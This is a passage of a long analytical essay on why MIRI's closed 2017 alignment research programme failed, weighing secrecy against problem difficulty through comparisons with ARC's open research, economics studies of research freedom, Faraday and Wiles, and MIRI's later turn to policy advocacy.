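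The harm became clear when the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on MIRI's closed research and since left. He pointed out enough problems with their research, and with their account of how it would help, that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had known about them. The main problem was that their ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for them to expect easy discoveries.

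Kwa's conversation with Shlegeris is the best evidence that isolation caused wasted effort, because Kwa learned something from it that he had not learned in months of isolated work. It is much weaker evidence that isolation causes failure, since Shlegeris gave him a reason to stop but no way to succeed. An open version of the project might well have failed too, but sooner and with less effort wasted.

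Kwa suggested reversing MIRI's order, so that a team would work in public until it started to produce impressive results and then go private. He thought the team would have some warning, because a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, and that being stuck was a sign that its ideas weren't very dangerous. Soares had wanted to start in private because publication is hard to undo. Kwa's order is better for a new team of junior researchers. It is riskier for someone whose early ideas are far ahead of everyone else's, but MIRI would have needed some evidence that it was in that position.

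### What the teammates and Soares answered

Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, objected to the tone of Kwa's account. He called his own experience "strongly positive" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He found the secrecy rules basically reasonable. He thought it odd that Kwa complained about the lack of concrete problems, because much of the skill they were trying to learn was turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem, and he thought they had done this quite a few times. But he estimated that poor communication between Soares and the team had slowed the project by about a factor of two, and he agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

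As an example of the work, Gillen described looking for the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent that represented the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of which facts depend on which others. Such an agent can sometimes replace one part of the diagram with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone. Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to model its own future planning, and each fix exposed another flaw. By the end they had unintentionally arrived at the reasons for some of MIRI's older public research, including logical induction.

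Gillen came away with more respect for that research, but said the exercise hadn't led to any insight new to other people. The exercise shows that a team in a closed project can get a kind of steady feedback by building small models and breaking them. It also suggests that the problem really was difficult, since the team kept reaching obstacles that MIRI had met years before. The team was not a fully independent check, though, because its members had learned to think about agents from MIRI.

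Barnett placed himself between the other two. He was disappointed by the lack of results but thought he had become much better at judging alignment proposals. He thought the team had often lost months on ideas Soares didn't find promising, and had understood what Soares wanted only around June 2023, when it was too late. He had started to wonder whether the technical problem was too hard even if MIRI's picture of it was entirely right.

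Kwa then asked Soares for his side and posted the response at the end of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. Soares, who had only skimmed the conversation, said it lacked context. By his account, Hebbar had suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends; Soares had not offered to run a mentoring programme. He was happy to give money but reluctant to give much attention, so they settled for occasional attention and gave it a "sad/grudging shot". In his view, much of what looked like needless error resulted from that compromise.

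On concrete problems, Soares remembered Kwa asking how to learn abstract skills by studying the inner workings of a small language model. Soares couldn't see how that would work but encouraged Kwa to follow his curiosity. When Kwa said the project felt fake, Soares answered that he would be doing experiments like that himself if he saw a way to solve alignment with them. He added that his own hopes weren't driving the project.

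His reply fairly answers the complaint about mentoring, and it means the team is a poor test of what Soares could do with his full effort. But he didn't discuss the info bubble. Readers hardly discussed it either, since many wanted to talk about how Soares treats colleagues. According to *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, Kwa found this a distraction from questions that interested him more, such as how infohazard policies slow research.

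### Switching to something that yields a paper

Kwa also supported the complaint about publication pressure. He had talked to dozens of people at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. His impression was that the average author there, faced with a problem as opaque as his team's, would "just give up and do something else that would yield a paper". Kwa said he had little machine learning experience, but his impression is close to what Yudkowsky and Wentworth describe, and he had no obvious reason to flatter MIRI.

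He also said that giving up isn't crazy, because a problem may be too hard or may depend on theory that doesn't exist yet. He planned to look for projects with better feedback, and was most excited about interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, and control, which aims to keep a system from doing damage even if it tries to. He had spent a year with no duty to publish, and he still moved towards more tractable work. Going a year without any sign of progress can make people leave hard problems, as can the need to publish papers.

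### The Alignment Research Center

If secrecy was the main obstacle, groups that work openly on similar problems should do clearly better. The closest comparison is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit at a researcher's invitation, describes ARC's reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. Like MIRI, ARC wants people to understand AI systems well enough to rely on them. MIRI hoped to replace gradient descent, while ARC accepts it and tries to explain the networks it produces.

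The Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently aims to predict how a network will behave from its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Developers usually estimate how often a network fails by running it on many random inputs and counting the failures, but they learn very little about rare disasters this way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it directly. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately and multiply the results, using about three million inputs in total.

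In 2025 ARC turned this into a standard for its own methods. An estimate from *N* random inputs has an expected squared error of *V/N*, where *V* is the variance of the network's output. ARC conjectures that, given a short enough explanation of a network's structure, some method can derive an estimate at least that accurate in about the same computing time. Before adopting this goal, ARC had no particular benchmark for whether a method was good enough. Afterwards it made conceptual and theoretical progress at what the post described as the fastest pace since 2022.

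The results so far are real but far from the goal. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that beats random sampling on a simple kind of network. If each layer has *n* units, sampling takes time proportional to *n*² for a given accuracy, and the new method takes time proportional to *n*. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But these networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything. ARC compared the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

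The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has struggled to fully explain trained networks far smaller than the largest AI systems, which have trillions of weights. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* introduced a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32. ARC had also put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights, which picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but had failed to fully explain it.

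Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he put its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary at about 10%. In the comments he wrote that ARC couldn't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". One reader replied with what he described as an exact account of the 432-weight network, but he kept the code private for fear of misuse and offered to show it only to ARC's staff. Other readers therefore couldn't check it, just as MIRI's donors couldn't check its unpublished research.

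ARC has made use of its openness. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, to anyone who wanted to understand the objections. No former member of the 2017 programme has published anything comparable. Yet ARC's researchers mostly credit their progress to something other than openness. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a cycle in which the new standard produced concrete technical problems, work on those problems clarified the larger picture, and the clearer picture led to more technical progress.

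A closed group could have used a benchmark like this too, because checking whether a method is more accurate than random sampling doesn't require outside readers. The method that beat sampling in 2026 was a version of one that ARC had introduced in 2022, and ARC says it found the crucial details only because it had reoriented its work around that benchmark. This suggests that MIRI's lack of a measure of progress towards its goal may have hurt it more than its lack of readers. Soares would presumably answer that he would have used such a measure if he had known of one. A benchmark can also mislead, and ARC's clearest success so far concerns untrained networks, which nobody deploys.

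### Other open work

Agent foundations research has also continued outside MIRI. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) asks what any capable agent must have inside it. Classical results show that an agent can act optimally if it has a model of its environment, but not that it needs one. According to a theorem from 1970, successful control does require a model, but the definition of "model" was so loose that on a simple task, an agent that always did the same thing could count as having one. At ICML in 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result for agents that can see everything relevant about their environment and don't act at random. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of how its actions change its environment.

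MIRI's researchers wanted to be able to make this sort of statement about agents, and a leading machine learning conference published this one. Publication pressure therefore doesn't exclude all foundational work, at least once the work has produced a theorem. But the theorem shows that a capable agent has a picture of the world, and doesn't show how to give the agent acceptable goals. Progress on the older questions has also been slow, and Demski was still working on tiling agents in 2024.

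Newcomers to this research now face some of the pressure that MIRI tried to remove. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, expects its theory fellows to produce papers, technical reports or other concrete output by the time they finish. It also warns that theory usually takes longer than experiments, and expects many fellows to keep refining their results afterwards.

Kwa mentioned another open group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He had heard that researchers there used a method like Soares's, in which they start from two intuitions that seem to conflict and work through examples and proofs until they resolve the conflict. In their case, theorems implied that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour alone, yet people routinely do. The Berkeley researchers soon resolved this confusion and moved on to ordinary theory and experiments, a stage Kwa's team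 never reached. He guessed the Berkeley problem was simpler. He also thought the resulting line of research "didn't go anywhere", so resolving a confusion quickly and in the open doesn't guarantee a useful result.

Two much larger groups have retreated from the attempt to understand neural networks completely. Nanda and Smith (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress with experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey cited both the urgent need to investigate and monitor today's models and the difficulty of fully explaining a model's mechanisms.

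Someone who blames publication pressure could read both changes as researchers again moving towards work that shows results. That makes them weaker evidence about difficulty than ARC is, because ARC has kept working on the hard version and still can't explain a network with a few hundred weights. The large teams did at least leave a record of what went wrong. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists, among DeepMind's output, a report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into parts that people can read. Researchers considering the tool can now look up where it fell short.

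### Weighing the causes

Open groups have produced more results that others can use, but none has solved MIRI's problem or one of similar ambition, which is the more important test of whether isolation caused the failure. Secrecy alone is therefore a weak explanation for the failure, though it better explains why people took so long to recognise it. Feedback from a single outside conversation would have led Kwa to leave earlier, and better feedback from living together led MIRI's researchers to change course faster in 2020.

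The difficulty of the problem fits more of the evidence. Developers still train their strongest systems by gradient descent, and nobody has published a method as general and also easy to aim. According to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. But difficulty is also the easiest explanation to defend after any failure, and ARC's struggles support it only indirectly. They show how hard it is to explain networks produced by gradient descent, a task MIRI hoped to avoid by building something else.

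Kwa suggested, more specifically, that the problem might be hard because theorists were trying to get too far ahead of the data. He recalled from a talk that many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to work out the basic mysteries of life from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann got as far as arguing that organisms must pass on information in digital form, but researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. In a comment on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a reader disputed this and several of his other examples and defended early work on clearing up confusions. Kwa accepted that the comment added important context and withdrew a similar argument about Einstein. The history is too contested to settle much, but if Kwa is right, the 2017 programme might have failed even if MIRI had published its work, and the same ideas might do better once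 researchers know more about how capable systems work inside.

It is hard to tell a mistaken theory from a hard problem without seeing the theory. MIRI kept supporting the research on a smaller scale through 2022 and has announced no success, which slightly favours a flaw in the theory over bad luck in carrying it out. Because the research remains secret, an outsider can't look for a wrong assumption as Matolcsi could at ARC.

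Poor execution probably contributed. The programme had few managers and took longer than planned to hire engineers, and the later team lost time through bad communication. But if such problems wasted half of the 2017 programme's working time, a perfectly run version would have done as much in three and a half years as the real one would have done in seven. That would have changed the outcome only if the real programme could have solved the problem in seven years.

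ARC's history makes lack of time a more plausible explanation for MIRI's failure than it first seems. ARC's best period began in 2025, roughly four years after its founding, and ARC took about another year to publish its result on untrained networks. If Christiano had closed ARC after three and a half years, he would have missed most of what it now counts as progress. But the comparison with MIRI is limited, because Soares and Yudkowsky stopped after losing hope, not in the middle of an advance. Soares had still been hopeful a year earlier, though.

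The problem's difficulty therefore looks like the main cause, perhaps together with a flawed theory, while isolation made the failure slower and less useful to everyone else. This judgment could change somewhat if an open group succeeds. But ARC's researchers, for example, now do their technical work with extensive help from AI and are hiring someone to automate more of it. If they succeed in 2027, they will have had help that no group had in 2018, so their success would be weak evidence about whether MIRI should have published.

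### How much one failure can show

Even if isolation had no effect, MIRI's failure would be only one observation. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much that failure could change a reasonable person's view of publication pressure.

Take the earlier example of a team with a 5% chance of success under ordinary pressure. Someone is undecided between two views: that freedom from the pressure raises this chance to *p*, and that freedom makes no difference. They give each view a probability of 50%. Then they watch one free team fail. By Bayes' rule, their new probability that freedom helps is

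(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + 0.95).

The numerator is the chance of failure if freedom helps, and 0.95 is the chance of failure if it doesn't. The two starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. The same reasoning gives *p* / (*p* + 0.05) after a success.

| Claimed chance of success with freedom | Belief that freedom helps, after one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
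| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Someone who thought that freedom from publication pressure doubles a small chance of success would need to see about 12 independent failures before their belief fell to 34%. They would have learned much more from a success, because successes are rare whether or not freedom helps.

The modest claim in the top row is probably the realistic one for this kind of research. Christiano gives his own open and well-regarded organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and Daniel Dewey once gave similar odds that MIRI's older work would be very helpful. People who know such projects well don't expect most of them to succeed, whatever their rules about publishing.

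The calculation also assumes that the team was free. MIRI's researchers had little duty to publish, but they were under other pressures. If there was only a 50% chance that they had the kind of freedom the claim is about, even the belief in the bottom row falls only to 36%, instead of 10%.

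## What happened when other researchers were freed from publishing

Economists have measured what researchers in other fields do when they get more freedom. None of the researchers they studied was in quite MIRI's position. Most kept publishing, and they gained freedom from early judgement, from rivals, or from having to show unfinished work.

### Freedom from deadlines and rivals

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biologists through five-year appointments and lets them choose their projects. It usually renews the first appointment, and it gives anyone it drops about two more years of reduced support. Most of their colleagues rely on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Those grants are shorter, come with specific goals, and are hard to renew after a failure.

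In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared changes in the output of 73 Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with changes in the output of roughly 400 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records had looked most like those of the Hughes investigators.

By their estimate, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. These figures imply that each paper was about 40% more likely to reach the top 1% (1.96/1.39 ≈ 1.41), so greater output alone doesn't explain the increase. Hughes investigators also explored more new topics and had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

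This is the best evidence that freedom can help researchers make progress as well as choose problems. It supports the weak form of the claim, that freedom raises the odds, and the effect is close to a doubling. It also suggests that a free group will fail more visibly and more often along the way. However, part of the 96% could come from the generous money and prestige that Hughes investigators get along with their freedom, or from the institute being good at spotting promise that doesn't yet show in a publication record.

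The Hughes investigators were free from short-run judgement, but they still had to publish, and experts still reviewed them. Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in the 2017 programme after three and a half years. A Hughes investigator with nothing to show after that long would still have had a year and a half before the first review.

Tenure goes further, since a professor who has it can stop publishing and usually keep the job. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) considered whether tenure selects productive researchers, makes them work harder before they get it than after, or frees them to do risky work. They followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015 for at least five years on either side of the promotion.

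The academics published more each year until just before tenure, and then their output levelled off on average. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an account of the study from the business school where several of its authors work, output mostly held steady in laboratory subjects like biology and medicine but fell sharply in mathematics and business. Within five years of getting tenure, about two thirds of the professors had started on at least one topic that was new to them, and about a third had dropped an old one. Their most novel paper almost always came after tenure. But they produced fewer papers in the top 5% by citations for their subfield and year after tenure, and their most-cited paper typically came before it.

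So people seem to change what they work on when the pressure lifts, as critics of publication pressure would predict. It is less clear whether they make more progress. The drop in hits is probably exaggerated, because universities tend to promote people after a good run, and the years after a good run look worse on average even if nobody changes how they work. Age alone is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since Tripodi and colleagues didn't see that pattern among researchers at US national laboratories or at foreign universities without tenure. Still, they don't claim that tenure caused the patterns they found.

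A new topic is also not necessarily hard. Output fell most in mathematics, the field closest to MIRI's work. A mathematician who publishes less after tenure may be attempting something much harder or just working less. Nobody can tell which by counting papers, and Larks had the same difficulty with MIRI.

Publication pressure can also make people hurry. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data. The scores measure how well a team did the work, regardless of how interesting the protein is. Hill and Stein used what researchers could have known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would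 get, and called this prediction the structure's potential. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

In ordinary university and company laboratories, teams were over 60% more likely to end up racing another team on a high-potential structure. They finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

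To check whether important proteins are simply harder to work out, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care much less about being first, and only 19% of their structures have an accompanying paper, compared with 83% elsewhere. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but by less. Hill and Stein attribute 0.4 standard deviations of the decline in quality to competition, which they regard as a cautious estimate. In a survey experiment they also ran, researchers from several fields worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they believed that a project was very competitive.

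Structural-genomics groups illustrate Soares's point that papers take time. On average, they released their structures more than a year sooner than other laboratories, and adjusting for protein size hardly changed the gap. Other laboratories typically wait until they have a draft paper before they deposit anything, so at least some of that year is writing time. The structural-genomics groups gave up the paper but still put their results straight into a public archive, where other people could use them and standard measures showed how good they were. MIRI gave up sharing its results as well as writing papers. If it had done what the structural-genomics groups did, Soares could have posted his solution to the tiling problem without waiting to write it up.

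Hill and Stein found that more teams worked on the high-potential proteins, so the wish for credit was drawing researchers towards problems their field considered important. This is some evidence against the complaint about publication pressure, but it may not apply to alignment. Hill and Stein measured potential by expected citations, so importance and credit are nearly the same thing in their data. Yudkowsky and Wentworth's complaint is that the two don't match in alignment.

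### Sharing midway or only at the end

MIRI's researchers already had few deadlines, so the closest comparison is an experiment that varied only when people shared their work. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) randomly assigned 733 people to three groups in a two-week programming contest. Participants had to solve a problem from researchers at Harvard Medical School by writing a program that identified the gene segments in a long list of genetic sequences. A computer scored each program for speed and accuracy.

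In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In another, everyone could see each program as soon as somebody submitted it. The third group kept its code private for the first week and shared everything in the second.

| | Sharing only at the end | Private for a week, then shared | Sharing throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
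| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

People who worked in private tried harder. More of them took part, and those who answered a survey reported working about 14 hours, compared with 10 in the group that shared throughout. They also searched more widely, trying 27 combinations of techniques to the sharing group's 19, according to three experts who sorted the programs for Boudreau and Lakhani. Soares expected roughly this from isolation.

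But the sharing group found the best solution by a wide margin. Of its 33 active members, 30 studied other people's programs, looking at an average of 34 each. Most people's scores in this group rose together, close behind the leader's, while scores in the private group rose and fell independently. Every program in the sharing group used an approach from the better half of those tried in the whole experiment. The private group spent much of its extra effort on approaches that were never going to do well, and its members couldn't learn from each other's failures.

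Neither result is very secure. Each arrangement ran only once, so luck may explain some of the differences. In the sharing group, half the prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners had used, which halved the reward for coming first and may have discouraged some people. Boudreau and Lakhani also can't fully separate the narrower search from the lower effort, since people who submit fewer programs will usually try fewer approaches.

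They warn that sharing may not lead to higher scores on other problems. They think early sharing suits problems where people already know a good approach and need to improve it, while keeping work private until the end suits problems where trying many different approaches is valuable. In 2017 alignment looked much more like the second kind, so by this reasoning MIRI's choice was sensible at the time, even though the experiment's best program came from the group that shared.

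The private group had a big advantage over MIRI, though, because its members always knew whether they were improving. They couldn't see each other's code, but they got a score for every program they submitted and could see how they ranked. MIRI gave up outside criticism and had no similar score to replace it, so the experiment probably makes closed work look better than it was for MIRI.

The private group's variety also came from 46 people searching separately, whereas MIRI's closed programme was a single search by people who shared a view of the problem. By working in private, MIRI could give the field one more independent attempt, perhaps one that nobody else would have made. That may be worth having even if privacy makes the attempt less likely to succeed. But most of the benefit would then go to the field, and only if the field eventually learns what happened.

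The group that started in private and then shared tried almost as many approaches as the group that stayed private, and its typical member ended with the highest score of the three groups. MIRI described a similar plan in 2018, which was to work out its ideas first and decide later what to release. In the contest, sharing started after a week whether or not people felt ready. MIRI set no date for sharing, and the 2017 programme never reached that stage.

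### Faraday and Wiles

Soares compared MIRI's private research to Michael Faraday's notebooks, but Faraday published constantly while keeping them. He discovered electromagnetic induction, the effect that makes generators work, on 29 August 1831, and the Royal Society heard his paper on it that November. It was the first of about 30 instalments of his *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, published over the next quarter of a century. Faraday had a salaried post at the Royal Institution in London and no need to please a hiring committee, so he is a reasonable example of a scientist free from publication pressure. He used that freedom to publish a lot in his own way, with almost no mathematics.

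James Clerk Maxwell built his theory on those publications. He later wrote that he had decided to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read through the *Experimental Researches*. Faraday's laboratory diary didn't appear in print until the 1930s, more than fifty years after Maxwell's death. If MIRI had followed Faraday's example, it would have kept its notebooks private and published a readable instalment of its research every year or so.

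In 1846 Faraday even published a short speculation that Soares might have called rambling. *Thoughts on Ray-vibrations* suggested, with no equations and little evidence, that light might be a vibration in lines of force. Maxwell wrote in 1865 that this idea was the same in substance as his own electromagnetic theory of light. Most readers in 1846 probably got nothing out of the paper, as Soares would predict, but one reader who could use it was enough to make it worth publishing.

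Faraday did hold back an idea once. In March 1832 he gave the Royal Society a sealed note guessing that magnetic effects take time to travel and spread like waves. He wanted proof of the date in case he later confirmed the idea by experiment. The note stayed sealed until 1937. Faraday wanted credit, which is a form of publication pressure, and that pressure made him more secretive. Scientists who fear being beaten to a result may hide their work, so freedom from the pressure to claim credit could make research more open.

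Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of nearly solitary work, is a much better historical case for MIRI. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, curves given by a certain kind of cubic equation. Wiles, by then a professor at Princeton, set out to prove enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem. He told hardly anyone, because he thought interest from other mathematicians would destroy his concentration. To avoid suspicion, he published work he had already finished, a little at a time.

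This is very close to Soares's argument about focus. A mathematician with a secure job worked on a famously hard problem for seven years, without an audience, and made the breakthrough. Someone who had to produce new papers every year would have found that extremely difficult.

Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge in June 1993 and submitted it to a journal, which sent it to six referees, including Nicholas Katz, a Princeton colleague. Wiles had told Katz about his secret work early that year and had explained the hardest part to him in a course of lectures, and Katz had noticed nothing wrong. As a referee, Katz had to check every line, and within about two months he was raising questions about that same part. Wiles couldn't answer them because one step of the argument didn't work.

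Wiles couldn't repair the proof alone, so he brought in Richard Taylor, a former student. In September 1994, Wiles saw how to close the gap by returning to a method he had abandoned years earlier. The corrected proof appeared in 1995.

People can cite Wiles's case both for and against freedom from publishing. Isolation gave him the time and attention to build most of the proof, but he missed a serious error in it, and so did Katz, a friendly listener at his lectures. A formal review found the error quickly. MIRI's closed programme had colleagues who could listen as Katz did, but nobody in the position of a referee.

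Wiles also relied on other people's published work throughout, even while keeping his own work to himself. At a conference in 1991, his former supervisor, John Coates, told him that a student called Matthias Flach had developed a method that might help. Wiles spent a long time extending that method, and this was the part of his proof that later failed. MIRI could also read public machine learning research, but few people outside MIRI were working on an alternative to gradient descent, so it had less outside work to use.

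More importantly, Wiles knew what would count as success. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and anyone with the training could check his once he had one. MIRI was looking for better concepts and had no similar test for whether it had found them.

Cases like this also can't give anyone a success rate, because Wiles is famous for succeeding and few people write books about mathematicians who spent seven years alone on a problem and got nowhere. Even some who did announce a result fared less well. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages, much of it in a mathematical language of his own, that he said proved the abc conjecture, which concerns how addition and multiplication are related. Most number theorists couldn't follow it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they considered fatal, and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. Soares had hoped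 that isolation would let researchers work out a new way of dividing up a subject without translating each thought for outsiders, but Mochizuki's case shows how hard the translation can be if it is left until the end.

### Later closed AI groups

The most natural comparison for MIRI would be another alignment group that kept its work private, but there have been few, and their circumstances differ a lot.

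Conjecture's 2022 infohazard policy limited what its staff could tell each other, but the company still published some of its research, including work on interpreting neural networks. In 2023 it proposed building AI systems that reason in steps a person can follow, which is fairly close to what MIRI had wanted from its alternative to gradient descent. Conjecture's researchers may have been free of reviewers, but the company had investors and needed something to sell, and that pressure can also push people towards quick results.

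Safe Superintelligence has tried to remove commercial pressure as well. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would build only a safe superintelligent system, without the distraction of releasing other products first. Investors put in $1 billion within three months. The company looks like a purer test of the claim that freedom is enough for progress, because it has very able people, far more money than MIRI ever had, and no duty to publish or sell anything in the meantime.

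Sutskever has had some doubts about staying closed until the end. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in going straight for superintelligence, but gave two reasons the plan might change. Development might take a long time, and he had come to see a lot of value in having powerful AI out in the world for people to see. By then the company had released no product or technical research.

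## What the turn to policy and communication shows about the research

MIRI never returned to closed research on the scale of the 2017 programme. In December 2020 it described itself as regrouping, and it spent the next two years looking for another plan that might work. Since 2023 it has mainly tried to persuade governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had more than one reason for the change, and the reasons have different implications for whether freedom from publishing helps research. The change alone therefore doesn't show that the private research was worthless, though a critic of secrecy might take it as further proof.

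### From regrouping to campaigning

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI continued some research on a smaller scale, debated the risks with other researchers, and helped set up an office for other alignment groups. By its later figures, MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

Lack of money didn't force the cut. After large gifts in 2020 and 2021, MIRI could go years without a fundraiser. In 2024, a forum user called Roko wrote that MIRI had about $20 million in assets and 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022. At that year's rate of spending, it could have carried on for more than three and a half years without another donation. But it lacked research that its leaders believed in. A MIRI employee wrote in 2022 that the institute most wanted to hire people who could come up with promising new alignment ideas, and that such people seemed to be rare.

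OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. According to Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI reordered its priorities that year. Malo Bourgon, until then its chief operating officer, became chief executive, and Soares became president.

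In January 2024 Bourgon set out three objectives for MIRI: to work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, and to continue a portfolio of research. He expected the first two to rank above the third. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term.

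A new technical governance team began with Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who had just spent a year on Soares's closed project. It studies questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power that the most advanced AI needs. The team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several possible futures and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and then use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep the safe AI applications they already have.

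The agent foundations researchers fared worse from the change, since MIRI closed their team in 2024. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a reader wondered how Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and their colleagues would earn a living. By December 2025 MIRI was supporting only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, most of it for governance.

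In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. That December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. In early 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which more than covered the shortfall.

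MIRI now communicates constantly. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel with daily news and commentary, and reported that the governance team would present six papers at an ICML workshop. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a video intended for cinemas. It also asks people to pledge to join its march in Washington, which will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign up.

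### What happened to the nondisclosure rule

MIRI has apparently never announced an end to its rule of keeping most results internal. When a would-be donor brought up the secrecy in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, Duncan Sabien, the employee who called the agent foundations team a slam dunk, replied that MIRI had adopted "a stance of closed-by-default research years ago", but did not say whether the stance still applied. He thought that people slightly overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI.

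The rule matters less than it did, because MIRI has so little alignment research left to withhold. Its attitude to sharing had also begun to change before the turn to policy. In 2022 it pushed to publish its strategic thinking, including the 2017 document that grades AGI projects on how well they handle dangers. Staff had wanted to release that document for years but were never satisfied with a rewrite, so they published the draft. An employee explained that MIRI had become less sure of the best path, and that writing interfered less with Soares and Yudkowsky's other work because neither was focusing on alignment research any more.

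The same employee advised people with new research ideas to post them on LessWrong first, and wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches so that much of the field could then move to whichever worked best. In 2018 Soares had expected progress to come from a small group clearing up one confusion after another, which can be done in private. Hundreds of separate attempts help the field only if people share their results. The employee's hope is some evidence that MIRI's staff no longer expected a few people working in private to find the answer, though MIRI didn't present it as a rejection of the old policy.

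### A verdict on MIRI's own research

The simplest explanation for the turn is that MIRI's research had failed and the institute needed something else to do. The dates support this for the early years. MIRI started scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, but didn't begin moving to communication and governance until 2023. When it made the cuts, ChatGPT didn't exist and there was no policy campaign to fund.

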